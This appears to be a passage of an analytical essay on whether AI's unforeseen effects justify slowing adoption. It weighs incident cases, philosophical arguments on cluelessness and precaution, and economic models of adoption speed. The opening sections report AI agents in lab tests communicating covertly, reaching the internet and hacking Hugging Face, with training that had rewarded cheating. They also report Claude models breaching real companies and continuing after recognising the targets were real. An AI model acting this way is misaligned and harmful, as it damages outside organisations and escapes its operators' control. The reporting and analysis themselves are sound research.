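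OpenAI could have acted much sooner. The first message between agents dates from 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided not to stop the tests. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The security team rebuilt it, unintentionally deleting the messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says that the people handling this problem did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered. As at Three Mile Island, a warning had not reached the people who needed it. OpenAI also found that one earlier training run had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

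Outsiders have checked only part of this account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings came earlier, so OpenAI is the main source for its failure to act on them. It had little reason to invent facts that made it look worse, though it may have left some out.

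The attack prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. The models mistook real companies for part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a harmful program that ran on 15 outside computers in the hour or so before an automatic security system removed it.

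The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them only on 23 and 24 July. Two of the three organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. Anthropic mainly blames the way it ran the tests, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This explanation fits most of the record, but one model carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that it was attacking a real company. A newer model stopped when it realised this, which is encouraging, though it is a single case.

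Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. OpenAI and Anthropic were running these tests because they expected their models to become dangerous hackers, but they hadn't expected the tests to expose other companies to the danger. One of the METR investigators, who had worked on AI risk for years, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that parts of it surprised her. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their work afterwards. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release, according to OpenAI (2026), so a promise to delay deployment would not have protected Hugging Face.

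### How the cases compare

| Effect | Had anyone predicted it? | Who noticed? | How long did that take? | Has anyone undone it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Yes, including OpenAI staff | Users | A day or two | Yes, within about five days |
| Reliance on chatbots and harm to users in distress | Yes, since the 1970s | Users, families and clinicians | Months or longer | Partly |
| Fewer young workers in exposed jobs | Job losses, yes, but early evidence suggested beginners would gain | Economists with payroll records | Almost three years | No, and the gap is growing |
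| Attack on Hugging Face | In general terms | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Days for the attack, but weeks for the behaviour behind it | Mostly |
| Breaches in Anthropic's tests | In general terms | Anthropic | Up to three months | Repairs began in July |

The GPT-4o update is the clearest example of quick correction, and suggests that companies sometimes learn of a fault in time to fix it. Even so, OpenAI released the update after its testers had sensed a problem. OpenAI also failed to heed warnings about the harm that chatbots may have done to people in distress, and took much longer to act on them. It missed several chances to prevent the attack, which Hugging Face contained quickly.

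At least some people expected each of these effects, as we should expect when people have already listed nearly a hundred risks from AI. The effects still support premise 1, which needs only the broad sense of "unforeseen". They support premise 2 less well, because although the flattery and the reliance became clear only in use, OpenAI could have tested for both but had not. The effect on young workers' jobs is the best candidate for a harm that nobody could have found in a small trial, and perhaps the best support for premise 3, but its cause is also the least certain.

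These examples are also a biased sample. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year, and people remember the one that went wrong. On the other hand, Anthropic found its breaches only because another company's failure prompted it to check, so there may be other incidents that nobody has found.

None of these systems could do everything a person can, so the cases are weak evidence of how much harm human-level AI might do. They are better evidence about the companies trying to build it. OpenAI trusted a measure of approval over its own testers, OpenAI's staff did not pass on what they had seen, and Anthropic misunderstood what a contractor had set up. A more capable model might help people spot mistakes like these, as AI helped Hugging Face, but greater capability alone would not prevent them. Such a model could also do more damage before anyone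 noticed a mistake. Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and a system with human-level ability would have more techniques to choose from.

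## Is not knowing the effects a reason for caution?

People who otherwise disagree about AI often agree that nobody can predict its long-run effects. Some take this as a reason to slow down, and others as a reason to ignore the forecasts and go ahead.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI in a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. When printing began, nobody really knew what it would change. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's religious wars. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing. He says the same of fire, and adds that nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels either.

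He concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He suspects that people overrate extinction because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to imagine all the ways a society might cope. So the longer they reason about the future from scratch, the gloomier they get.

Cowen's second argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that keeping things as they are is not an option. Most living Americans have known only a period in which their country was dominant and technology did not change radically, and he thinks this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. People must therefore choose between two uncertain futures, and only one offers the benefits of AI, which might include help with other threats to humanity. He would also rather the United States led than China, and doubts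 that countries would agree to slow down together. He is not against safety work, and has funded some alignment research.

The historical argument shows that adopting a technology without knowing its effects can be the right decision. It doesn't show that it usually is, because Cowen picked printing and fire knowing how they had turned out. Someone else could pick asbestos and leaded petrol to argue the opposite, and no list of past technologies could include one that had killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. Cowen also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of forecast he says nobody can make.

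### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander objected to this reasoning, although he thought AI would probably not cause human extinction and put the chance that it would at 33%.

He asks what we should think if astronomers saw a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but nobody would conclude that there was no need to worry. He then tries three ways of improving Cowen's argument:

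- Disasters that kill everyone are rare, so we should assume that this one is unlikely too. But rare among what? None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. About a dozen times, however, an ancestor of ours gave way to a more intelligent species and died out, which suggests a risk near 100%.
- Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. But if it is one of a hundred, and each counts equally, anyone could halve the risk by thinking up another hundred.
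- Nobody has proved that AI will be catastrophic. Early in 2020, nobody had proved that the new coronavirus spread between people either, and some doctors wrongly took this as reassurance.

Anthropologists would dispute how far the newer species caused the older ones to die out, but Alexander only needs to show that the answer depends on which comparison we choose. He shows that not knowing the effects is not evidence of safety.

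He doesn't answer Cowen's stronger argument, though, and never quotes the passage saying that things can't be kept as they are. If the future without AI is dangerous too, someone could accept a serious risk from AI without thinking that AI will turn out fine.

That argument still depends on forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that wars, pandemics and other dangers have a 10% chance of ruining civilisation this century, and that AI would halve that chance. Building AI then reduces the total risk only if AI's own chance of ruining civilisation is below about 5%. At Alexander's figure, building it would be a terrible mistake, while at 1% it would be a good bet. Cowen cannot say which figure is closer to the truth without making the kind of estimate he tells others not to make. His argument also doesn't settle how fast to go, because even if AI has to be built eventually, society can still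 wait for safety checks.

Alexander says you should give a statement a probability of 50% if you are totally uncertain about it, but this cannot work for three or more outcomes that exclude one another. Someone equally ignorant about whether AI will bring lasting prosperity, permanent dictatorship or extinction cannot give each of them 50%, because the total would be 150%.

### Do unknown benefits cancel unknown harms?

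If we know nothing about an effect, it seems as likely to be good as bad. The unknown benefits of AI might then offset the unknown harms, and we could decide from the foreseeable effects alone. Philosophers have examined this idea in a debate about what they call cluelessness.

The philosopher James Lenman started the current debate in 2000 by attacking consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. He argued that we can foresee hardly any of them. For example, stopping to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that night. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your stopping. Lenman also imagines Allied commanders choosing between two beaches for the D-Day landings. They have no military reason to prefer either, but landing at one of them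 will break a dog's leg. He finds it hard to believe that the dog should matter much when one beach is probably far better for the war and nobody knows which.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), agrees that the unforeseen effects of an act do not cancel out. If an act has 10,000 separate effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or worse, the world will end up, on average, about 80 units better or worse. That is far more than the benefit of helping one person across a road, so nobody can be confident that helping that person will turn out for the best.

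But a decision depends on what we can expect beforehand. Suppose there is a small probability *p* that helping her leads to the birth of a dictator who does harm *H*. Not helping her could also lead to his birth, and we have no reason to think that less likely. The expected harm is therefore *pH* whether we help or not, so this possibility gives us no reason to prefer either choice. The same is true of every other such pair of possibilities, so the decision depends only on the foreseeable effects.

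This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no more evidence for one than for another. Alexander's 50% rule is a version of it. Greaves describes the same difficulty. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf you cannot see, the chance that it is red might be a half, because it is either red or not, or one in ten, because you can think of ten colours. She concludes that the principle holds only in some cases, including those where the stories match exactly. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), thinks that nobody can justify the principle independently but that we couldn't make practical decisions without it.

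Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Charities that hand out bed nets against malaria measure their success mainly by the number of young children they save. But a child who survives adds to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children too. Some people think the world has too many people, and others think it has too few. Their arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to give them equal weight. Greaves uses the term complex cluelessness for cases like this, in which we have some reasons to expect good unforeseen effects and some to expect bad ones, and do not know how to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later reply, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she allows.

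If the distinction holds, human-level AI is a complex case. People adopt technologies for the benefits they can see, so the effects they miss may be mostly harmful. But a machine that can do research might also make many useful discoveries that nobody expects. Since these arguments are not symmetrical, we can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, but we also can't assume that they are bad on balance.

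For example, suppose that the foreseeable effects of building such a system are worth 10 points, and that its unforeseen effects will be worth either plus 30 or minus 30. If the two are equally likely, the expected value of building it is 10 points. But the evidence may be consistent with any probability of the bad outcome from 40% to 70%, in which case the expected value ranges from plus 16 to minus 2.

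Greaves discusses several rules for cases where reasonable estimates disagree about which option is better, and two of them don't favour caution. A permissive rule allows an option unless another is better on *every* reasonable estimate, so you may build the system or not. A strict rule forbids an option if another is better on *any* reasonable estimate, so both choices are wrong.

Cowen had replied to Lenman in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), long before he wrote about AI. He replaces the dog with a hundred civilians, who will die if the Allies land at one beach but not at the other. The commanders should obviously spare them, although they still do not know which beach is better for the war. He also supposes that the commanders know nothing about their chances except that one beach would be better in a windstorm, which is very unlikely. They should still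 choose that beach, because even slight evidence about something very important can decide the matter.

By this standard, a slight reason to expect catastrophe from AI should count for a lot, unless there is a comparable reason to expect an equally large benefit. Cowen could answer that arguments about AI do not provide even slight evidence, but he would have to show what is wrong with them, and in 2023 he declined to debate them on their own terms.

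### Harms that cannot be undone

Even if unknown harms and benefits are equally likely and equally large, it is only partly right that harms nobody can undo should count for more. Suppose a technology has an unknown effect that is equally likely to be worth plus 100 or minus 100 points a year for fifty years. If the effect is bad and people can remove the technology after five years, they lose 500 points. If it is good, they keep the technology and gain 5,000. On average they gain 2,250 points, so not knowing the effect is a reason to try the technology.

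If people cannot remove the technology, they either lose or gain 5,000 points, and the average is zero. So when harms are hard to undo, people lose a good reason to experiment, but this alone does not give them a reason to refuse.

Not knowing a technology's effects gives people a reason for caution if they can get most of its benefits later. Suppose they would lose 500 points by waiting five years for a good technology, but 5,000 by adopting a bad one that they cannot remove. How long they should wait depends on what they would learn in the meantime, which economists have studied with formal models. Extinction is the extreme case because it would leave nobody to benefit from later inventions, whereas people who miss one invention can still benefit from the next.

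But some missed benefits are lost for good. If penicillin had been delayed from 1945 to 1950, some of the patients it saved in those years would have died before they could take it. Permanent effects can also be good, as when vaccination wiped out smallpox. The argument for caution therefore works for a technology whose harms will last and whose benefits will still be available in a few years, but not for every technology with lasting effects.

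### Sunstein on precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to prevent a possible serious harm even if the evidence is speculative and prevention is expensive. He argues that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, if a regulator approves new drugs quickly, some will injure patients, but if it approves them slowly, other patients will die waiting.

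He thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and to fear an unfamiliar danger more than a familiar one. Someone who thinks about AI this way may count the jobs it could destroy but not the diseases it could help cure.

Sunstein still supported some precaution, and proposed narrower principles for two kinds of harm. If a harm might be irreversible, governments should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open until they know more, much as people pay for insurance. If a harm might be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is, governments should give special attention to the worst outcomes, and sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He added that they must consider the downsides of the precautions, which can also do irreversible or catastrophic harm.

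The insurance principle suits unforeseen effects better than the worst-case rule does. A company that keeps control of its model can withdraw it, and this precaution works even against a fault that nobody has imagined. To use the worst-case rule, governments have to describe the worst outcome of each choice, and the same disaster may follow from both. For example, AI might help a terrorist to create a new disease, but doctors without AI might fail to stop one that arose naturally. A government could not then use Sunstein's worst-case rule to choose between them.

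### Large effects and leverage

In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel raised the possibility that we may be unable to do anything useful about AI even if its effects will be enormous. He told people who wanted to improve the distant future to look for leverage, meaning an outcome that could go either way and will then stay predictably good or bad for a very long time. The wheel, steel and electricity changed the world, but it is hard to say what anyone could have done early on to improve their long-run effects. He made the same point with the example of an Englishman in 1780.

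He also thought that outcomes rarely stay fixed for centuries. The major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but he found few other examples. Even if people could make an outcome last, they would struggle to know what their descendants would want. He did not expect any truly irreversible decisions about AI soon. When a questioner suggested that AI might differ from the steam engine because it can solve problems, he replied that people might gradually hand control to machines until they could no longer take it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long period, but he doubted that anyone alive today could do much about it if it took a thousand years.

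Garfinkel's standard is much higher than the argument from unforeseen effects requires. He was looking for outcomes that last for many generations, but a harm that takes forty years to repair is already hard to undo. Asbestos and CFCs meet this lower standard, though they fall far short of his. The Englishman also had more influence over the harms of his own time than over distant ones. In 1775 the surgeon Percivall Pott reported that soot was giving chimney sweeps cancer, and in 1788 Parliament set a minimum age of eight for their apprentices, though many masters ignored it. Someone in 1780 could have campaigned for a stricter law than this, but not against global warming, because nobody showed that carbon dioxide traps heat until the 1850s.

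Garfinkel called his doubts far from decisive. He still thought AI was a more promising field to work in than most, partly because he guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on its very long-term effects.

In reply to Garfinkel, Ngo guessed in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* that AI will develop faster than the industrial revolution did, so fewer people will hold power during the change and it should be easier to influence. The argument has some merit, because a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems today, whereas nobody in 1780 could have gathered everyone who was going to build a steam engine.

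But a fast transition leaves less time to notice mistakes, although AI Impacts notes that AI might also help people take part in decisions more quickly. Concentrated power also helps only if the people who hold it use it well. Ngo argues in the same post that nobody would be safe to trust with absolute power over the long-term future, and he doubts that any existing institution would be much safer. A fast transition may therefore be easier to steer but harder to correct, and being able to correct mistakes matters more when nobody knows where the dangers are.

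Garfinkel and Ngo also worry about people who keep a conclusion while changing their reasons for it. Garfinkel admits that his main worry had shifted from accidents to political instability. Ngo thinks that the number of different arguments for AI safety is weak evidence against their quality, though he points out that people in the 1930s could have had several different reasons to fear nuclear weapons and still have been right. The argument from unforeseen effects is especially easy to fall back on because it can be true without any particular disaster happening. That is a good reason to test it against the record of earlier technologies rather than accept it because it sounds modest.

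### How large is "large"?

AI Impacts also criticises the argument from large impacts for being vague. On its fuller page about the argument, it asks what counts as a single development. "AI" covers many technologies, and the more of them we group together, the larger the effect will seem. We could instead ask about one improvement to one program, or about the whole of modern science.

The baseline for judging AI's effects is also unclear. Those effects would be large compared with a world that never changed, but as Cowen says, such a world is not an option. AI Impacts adds that the size of an effect is most useful for ruling out trivial questions, such as which jam to buy. It helps much less in choosing between two large causes when one person can make only a tiny difference to either.

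This criticism barely weakens the argument from unforeseen effects, which depends on whether harms appear late and are hard to undo, not on how important the technology is. But anyone making the argument needs to specify what people are adopting, since a hospital can stop using one scheduling program without stopping everything else that people call AI.

AI Impacts' other objection is that minor acts can also have large effects. If a butterfly can cause a hurricane, so can going for a walk, and by the same reasoning perhaps we should never leave the house. Greaves's distinction helps here, because staying at home is just as likely to cause the hurricane, so the possibility gives us no reason to choose either. The choice between pursuing human-level AI and waiting is not balanced in this way. If a country gives most of its office work to machines and young people stop learning to do it, the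 country will find it hard to reverse the decision, whereas if it waits, it can still hand the work over later.

### What survives

Research towards human-level AI could still have lasting consequences that nobody expected, since none of these objections rules that out. But the objections do defeat the quick argument for caution that we should stop because we do not know what will happen, since we also do not know what will happen if we stop.

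Not knowing the effects is a stronger reason for caution about some uses of AI than about others. If an AI system could find a cure for a fatal disease, a year's delay would mean deaths that the cure could have prevented. If it would replace trainee accountants, a year's delay would mostly cost money, while a profession that stopped training people might take decades to rebuild. But the same general system might do both jobs, so a government that delayed the research would delay the cure too. It would usually do better to slow the uses that are hard to reverse, as long as the research itself could not do similar harm. The attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test, shows that this condition may not hold.

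## When is it better to adopt slowly?

Waiting is worthwhile when people will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. Suppose a government could build a dam worth 10 points, but the dam would destroy a valley that is equally likely to be worth 18 points or nothing. On average the valley is worth 9, so building the dam looks slightly better. But if scientists will know the valley's value in a year, the government can wait, then build the dam only if the valley is worth nothing. That plan is worth 14 points on average, so it beats building now even if the delay loses a point. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open its option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who compare only the averages will make irreversible choices too readily, even if they do not mind taking risks.

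Economists have since applied this reasoning to AI. Two of their models lead to very different recommendations, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

### If time reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" arrives at an unknown date, and every sector using the new technology then does damage each year. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot. For example, schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

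The table lists the symbols, with values for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality | 1.5 |
| Qₒ, Qₙ | Quality of the old and new technologies | 1 and 1.5 |
| gₒ, gₙ | Yearly growth in the two qualities | 1%, and 3% or 4% |
| ρ | Discount rate, at which future gains and losses count for less | 5% |
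| μ | Probability that a disaster is coming, if none has happened yet | Starts at 50% |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
| η | Probability that a sector using the technology is stuck with it | 50% |

Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Their belief changes according to the rule

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

From a starting value of 50%, the probability of a disaster falls by a little over one percentage point in the first year. The odds halve about every 14 years.

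Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology for one year, which is 0.5 in the example. The right side is the expected loss from that year's risk, which is the chance that a disaster happens and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the loss if it does. The first term in the brackets is all the future output the sector would have had from the old technology, and the second is the net damage the sector will do instead. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows at rate g into a single present value.

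If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the two terms are 25 and 37.5, so a stuck sector loses 62.5. The expected annual loss from the risk is then about 1.56μ, and the gain of 0.5 exceeds it only when μ, the probability of disaster, is below 0.32. If the technology improves by 4% a year, the second term doubles to 75, a stuck sector loses 100, and the gain exceeds the expected loss only when μ is below 0.20.

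Starting from 50%, if both qualities stay constant, it takes about 15 years without a disaster to reach the first threshold and 28 to reach the second. The chance that the disaster happens during those 15 years is about one in four. If it does, society will have missed some gains but will not be stuck with the damage. If the qualities grow, the waits shorten to about 6.5 and 12 years, because the old technology falls further behind and keeping it means giving up more, though the wait is still longer for the faster-growing technology.

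It can make sense to delay a technology for longer because it is improving faster. Faster growth increases the loss from being stuck, because the damage grows along with the technology's quality, but it doesn't change what society gains by adopting this year instead of next year, which is 0.5 either way. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also come far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

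This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefit. If δ is only 0.5, a stuck sector still produces 0.75 a year after subtracting the damage, compared with 1 from the old technology. It would catch up in about 14 years at 3% growth and in less than 10 years at 4%, so faster growth makes being stuck less serious. For damage this small, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

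The damage also has to grow as the technology improves. In an appendix to the working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) show that if the damage stays fixed, faster growth again favours faster adoption. They think growing damage is more realistic for AI, since disinformation does more harm when AI writes better. That seems right for deliberate misuse but is less obvious for lost skills, because once pupils have stopped practising, a better AI may do them little further harm.

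The discount rate matters at least as much. If it were 8% instead of 5%, the thresholds in the example would be about 0.68 and 0.61, and society should adopt at once from a starting point of 50%. In this model, a stuck sector does damage for ever, so the loss depends heavily on how much weight people give to the distant future.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial chance of disaster is 20% and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and adoption speeds up as people become more confident. All sectors have adopted after about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Part of this delay comes not from danger but from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it started out 50% better, the same formula would give about 29 years at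 the lower growth rate, but still about 56 at the higher one. They warn that nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so the figures are not a timetable for AI.

### Why firms would adopt too fast

In this model a firm keeps all the extra output from the new technology but bears only part of the damage. Suppose, in the worked example with 3% growth, the firm bears 1.1 of the 1.5 units of damage and the public bears the rest. If we put 1.1 in place of δ, the firm adopts once the probability of disaster is below about 62%. At 50% it adopts immediately, 15 years earlier than it should.

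A government could correct this with a tax equal to the expected damage that the firm ignores. The tax would start at 0.375 a year, a quarter of the firm's output, and fall as people grew more confident. When the probability reached 0.32, the tax would be 0.24, and the firm would adopt exactly when society wanted it to.

However, the right tax differs by sector, and governments rarely know enough to set each one. A single tax on all sectors would delay adoption but would not change which sectors went first. That is a problem if the firms with the least to lose do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media companies, which might profit from AI-written disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. Such a company would be among the first to adopt with or without the tax. If the order were completely wrong, the best a single tax could do is make every sector wait until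 the same date to adopt.

A government could instead let the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and make the others wait until a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox. They prove that some version of it is always better than leaving firms alone, as long as firms ignore part of the damage. Combining it with a tax is generally better still. A sandbox also requires less information than a separate tax for each sector, since the government only needs to identify the most dangerous ones. They compare it with the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for uses such as law enforcement, hiring and running critical infrastructure.

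The model also assumes that firms and the government agree about the probability of disaster. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) drops this assumption and finds that taxes no longer achieve the best result. In the worked example, suppose the government thinks the probability is 50% but the firm thinks it is 5%. The firm would pay the tax of 0.375 and adopt at once, because it would still expect to gain 0.125 a year and to lose only about 0.04. The government can't adjust the tax to each firm's beliefs because it doesn't know what they are.

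Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first decide whether a developer may release its system immediately or must run a limited test. The regulator then uses the test results to approve the system or withdraw it. In their model, this produces the best outcome for society. It improves on taxes because companies that build AI are often more optimistic about it than the public. But the method works only for harms that a limited test can reveal.

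### If only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this as a simplification, and argue that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it would reveal many of the harms people worry about. A laboratory study cannot measure how many workers employers will replace, or how schools will change once every pupil has a chatbot.

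Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, therefore assumes that people learn about harms only through adoption. His model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 3, and results in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. Let μ again be the probability that the technology is harmful, and let x be the share of possible users who adopt in the first period. If the technology is harmful, people find out by the end of that period with probability x, so if half of them adopt, the chance of discovering the harm is 50%.

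If people can undo adoption, they should usually try the technology. Full adoption tells them for certain whether it is harmful, and they keep it only if it is safe. This is worth

(1 − 3μ) + 0.9(1 − μ)

At a 30% chance of harm, trying the technology has an expected value of 0.73. At 40%, people expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, but the chance to continue using the technology if it proves safe is worth 0.54, so they still expect to gain 0.34 overall. They should refuse to try it only if the chance of harm is above about 49%.

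If people cannot undo adoption, its value is

x(1 − 3μ) + 0.9[(1 − μ) − 2μx² − 2μ(1 − x)]

The first part is the expected result of the first period. In the second period, everyone adopts unless the harm has appeared. If the technology is safe, it is worth 1. If it is harmful and people have found out, the share x who have already adopted are stuck, and each loses 2. If it is harmful and no one has noticed, everyone adopts and loses 2.

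More adoption in the first period makes people more likely to discover the harm, but also leaves more of them stuck with it. The best share to adopt in that period is x = 1/2 + (1 − 3μ)/(3.6μ), where μ is the chance of harm. This is about 59% when the chance of harm is 30%. At 40%, the formula gives 36%, but adopting that much loses about 0.09 overall, so people should not adopt at all.

| Chance of harm | Can people undo adoption? | Best adoption in the first period | Expected value |
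|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | Everyone | 0.73 |
| 30% | No | About 59% | 0.28 |
| 40% | Yes | Everyone | 0.34 |
| 40% | No | Nobody | 0 |

These figures are calculated directly from the payoffs because two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain errors. One gives 77% instead of 59%, and the other implies that a reversible technology is worth trying up to a 90% chance of harm. The errors do not affect the general argument, which Gans (2025) repeats in the published version.

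In Gans's model, learning can be a reason to adopt more, even when adoption is irreversible. If the chance of harm is between about 33% and 37%, adopting in the first period does more harm than good on average, but 40% to 50% of users should still adopt then because of what people will learn from it. Both optimists and mild pessimists should therefore choose partial adoption at first, though optimists should hold back only a little.

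If adoption is irreversible and the chance of harm is 40%, the best level of adoption would also rise from zero to about 78% if a government could cut the damage from 3 to 2. But Gans points out that when adoption is reversible, a smaller harm also makes it less valuable to find out about the harm early.

### Which kind of learning fits AI?

With the same numbers, it can be better for everyone to wait if tests can reveal the harm before anyone adopts. Suppose adoption is irreversible, the chance of harm is 30%, and a harmful technology has a 50% chance of failing a test during the first period. Everyone should wait for the results and adopt only if the test finds no harm. This is worth 0.36, compared with 0.28 for letting 59% of users adopt. If the chance of harm is 40%, waiting for the test is worth 0.18, whereas without a test people should never adopt.

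If people had to choose between testing and partial adoption when the chance of harm was 30%, testing would be better only if it had at least a 35% chance of catching the problem. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's study, therefore argues that the case for a pause depends on whether people can learn about the harms during the pause.

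Both kinds of learning have already happened with AI. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery before releasing it, but economists could detect a gap in young people's employment only after thousands of firms had begun using AI. Gans accepts that tests work well for many products, including drugs and buildings, but thinks they are less reliable for society-wide effects, such as those of the essay tool for schools.

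But society-wide effects are also a problem for Gans's argument. He assumes that adoption by half the users gives a 50% chance of discovering the harm, but a society-wide effect may stay hidden until nearly everyone has adopted. In the extreme case, where the harm appears only at full adoption, an irreversible technology with a 30% chance of harm is worth 0.19, the same as if people learned nothing, because they would discover the harm only when everyone was already stuck with it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and in this case adopting faster would not help.

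Harms that take a long time to appear create a similar problem. Using more asbestos in 1900 would have exposed more people decades before doctors could have recognised mesothelioma. Some harms become visible only after both wide use and time, and Gans's case for speeding up adoption works only if the evidence arrives before the technology is hard to give up.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to expand an irreversible technology. People learn about the technology's dangers both as the firm expands it and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society if the technology turns out well or suffer less if it turns out badly.

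The proposed solution is a limit on how much the firm can expand in each period, which the regulator raises faster or slower depending on the evidence. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only the information it has now. A firm that has learned something worrying can expand more slowly than the limit allows, and the regulator can trust that decision because the firm is at least as keen to expand as society is.

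Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society a better result than this speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however eager it is. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. It may not be the best rule for a particular firm, but it doesn't require the regulator to guess the firm's private beliefs, which is the problem Guerreiro and colleagues find with taxes.

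The models make the following assumptions.

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | Koh and Sanguanmoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns? | Society and firms, who share the same beliefs | A single planner | A firm and a regulator, and the firm may learn more |
| How do they learn? | Time passes | People use the technology | Both |
| Can adoption be undone? | In some sectors | Either fully or not at all | No |
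| What should society do? | Adopt gradually, starting with the safer sectors | Often adopt sooner in order to learn, especially if adoption is reversible | Limit the speed and revise the limit as evidence arrives |

Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumptions seem to fit human-level AI best, although adopting a hosted AI model is easier to undo than they assume. A government also cannot use their model alone to decide how fast to go, because that still depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how quickly people would learn about it.

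How much people learn from a delay depends partly on how they use it, though the argument so far assumes they learn at some known rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, research on making models more capable, and research on making them safer. The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. This argument mainly concerns other harms, but the question of how to use the time is the same. The paper's figures are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and were not estimated from data.

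Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. In his example, a regulator wants to keep the risk below about 1% a month without delaying development by more than a year. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the research has to halve the risk nearly six times. This would take about 17 months with all the laboratory's computing power, and the regulator's deadline allows 30 months for everything. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both targets.

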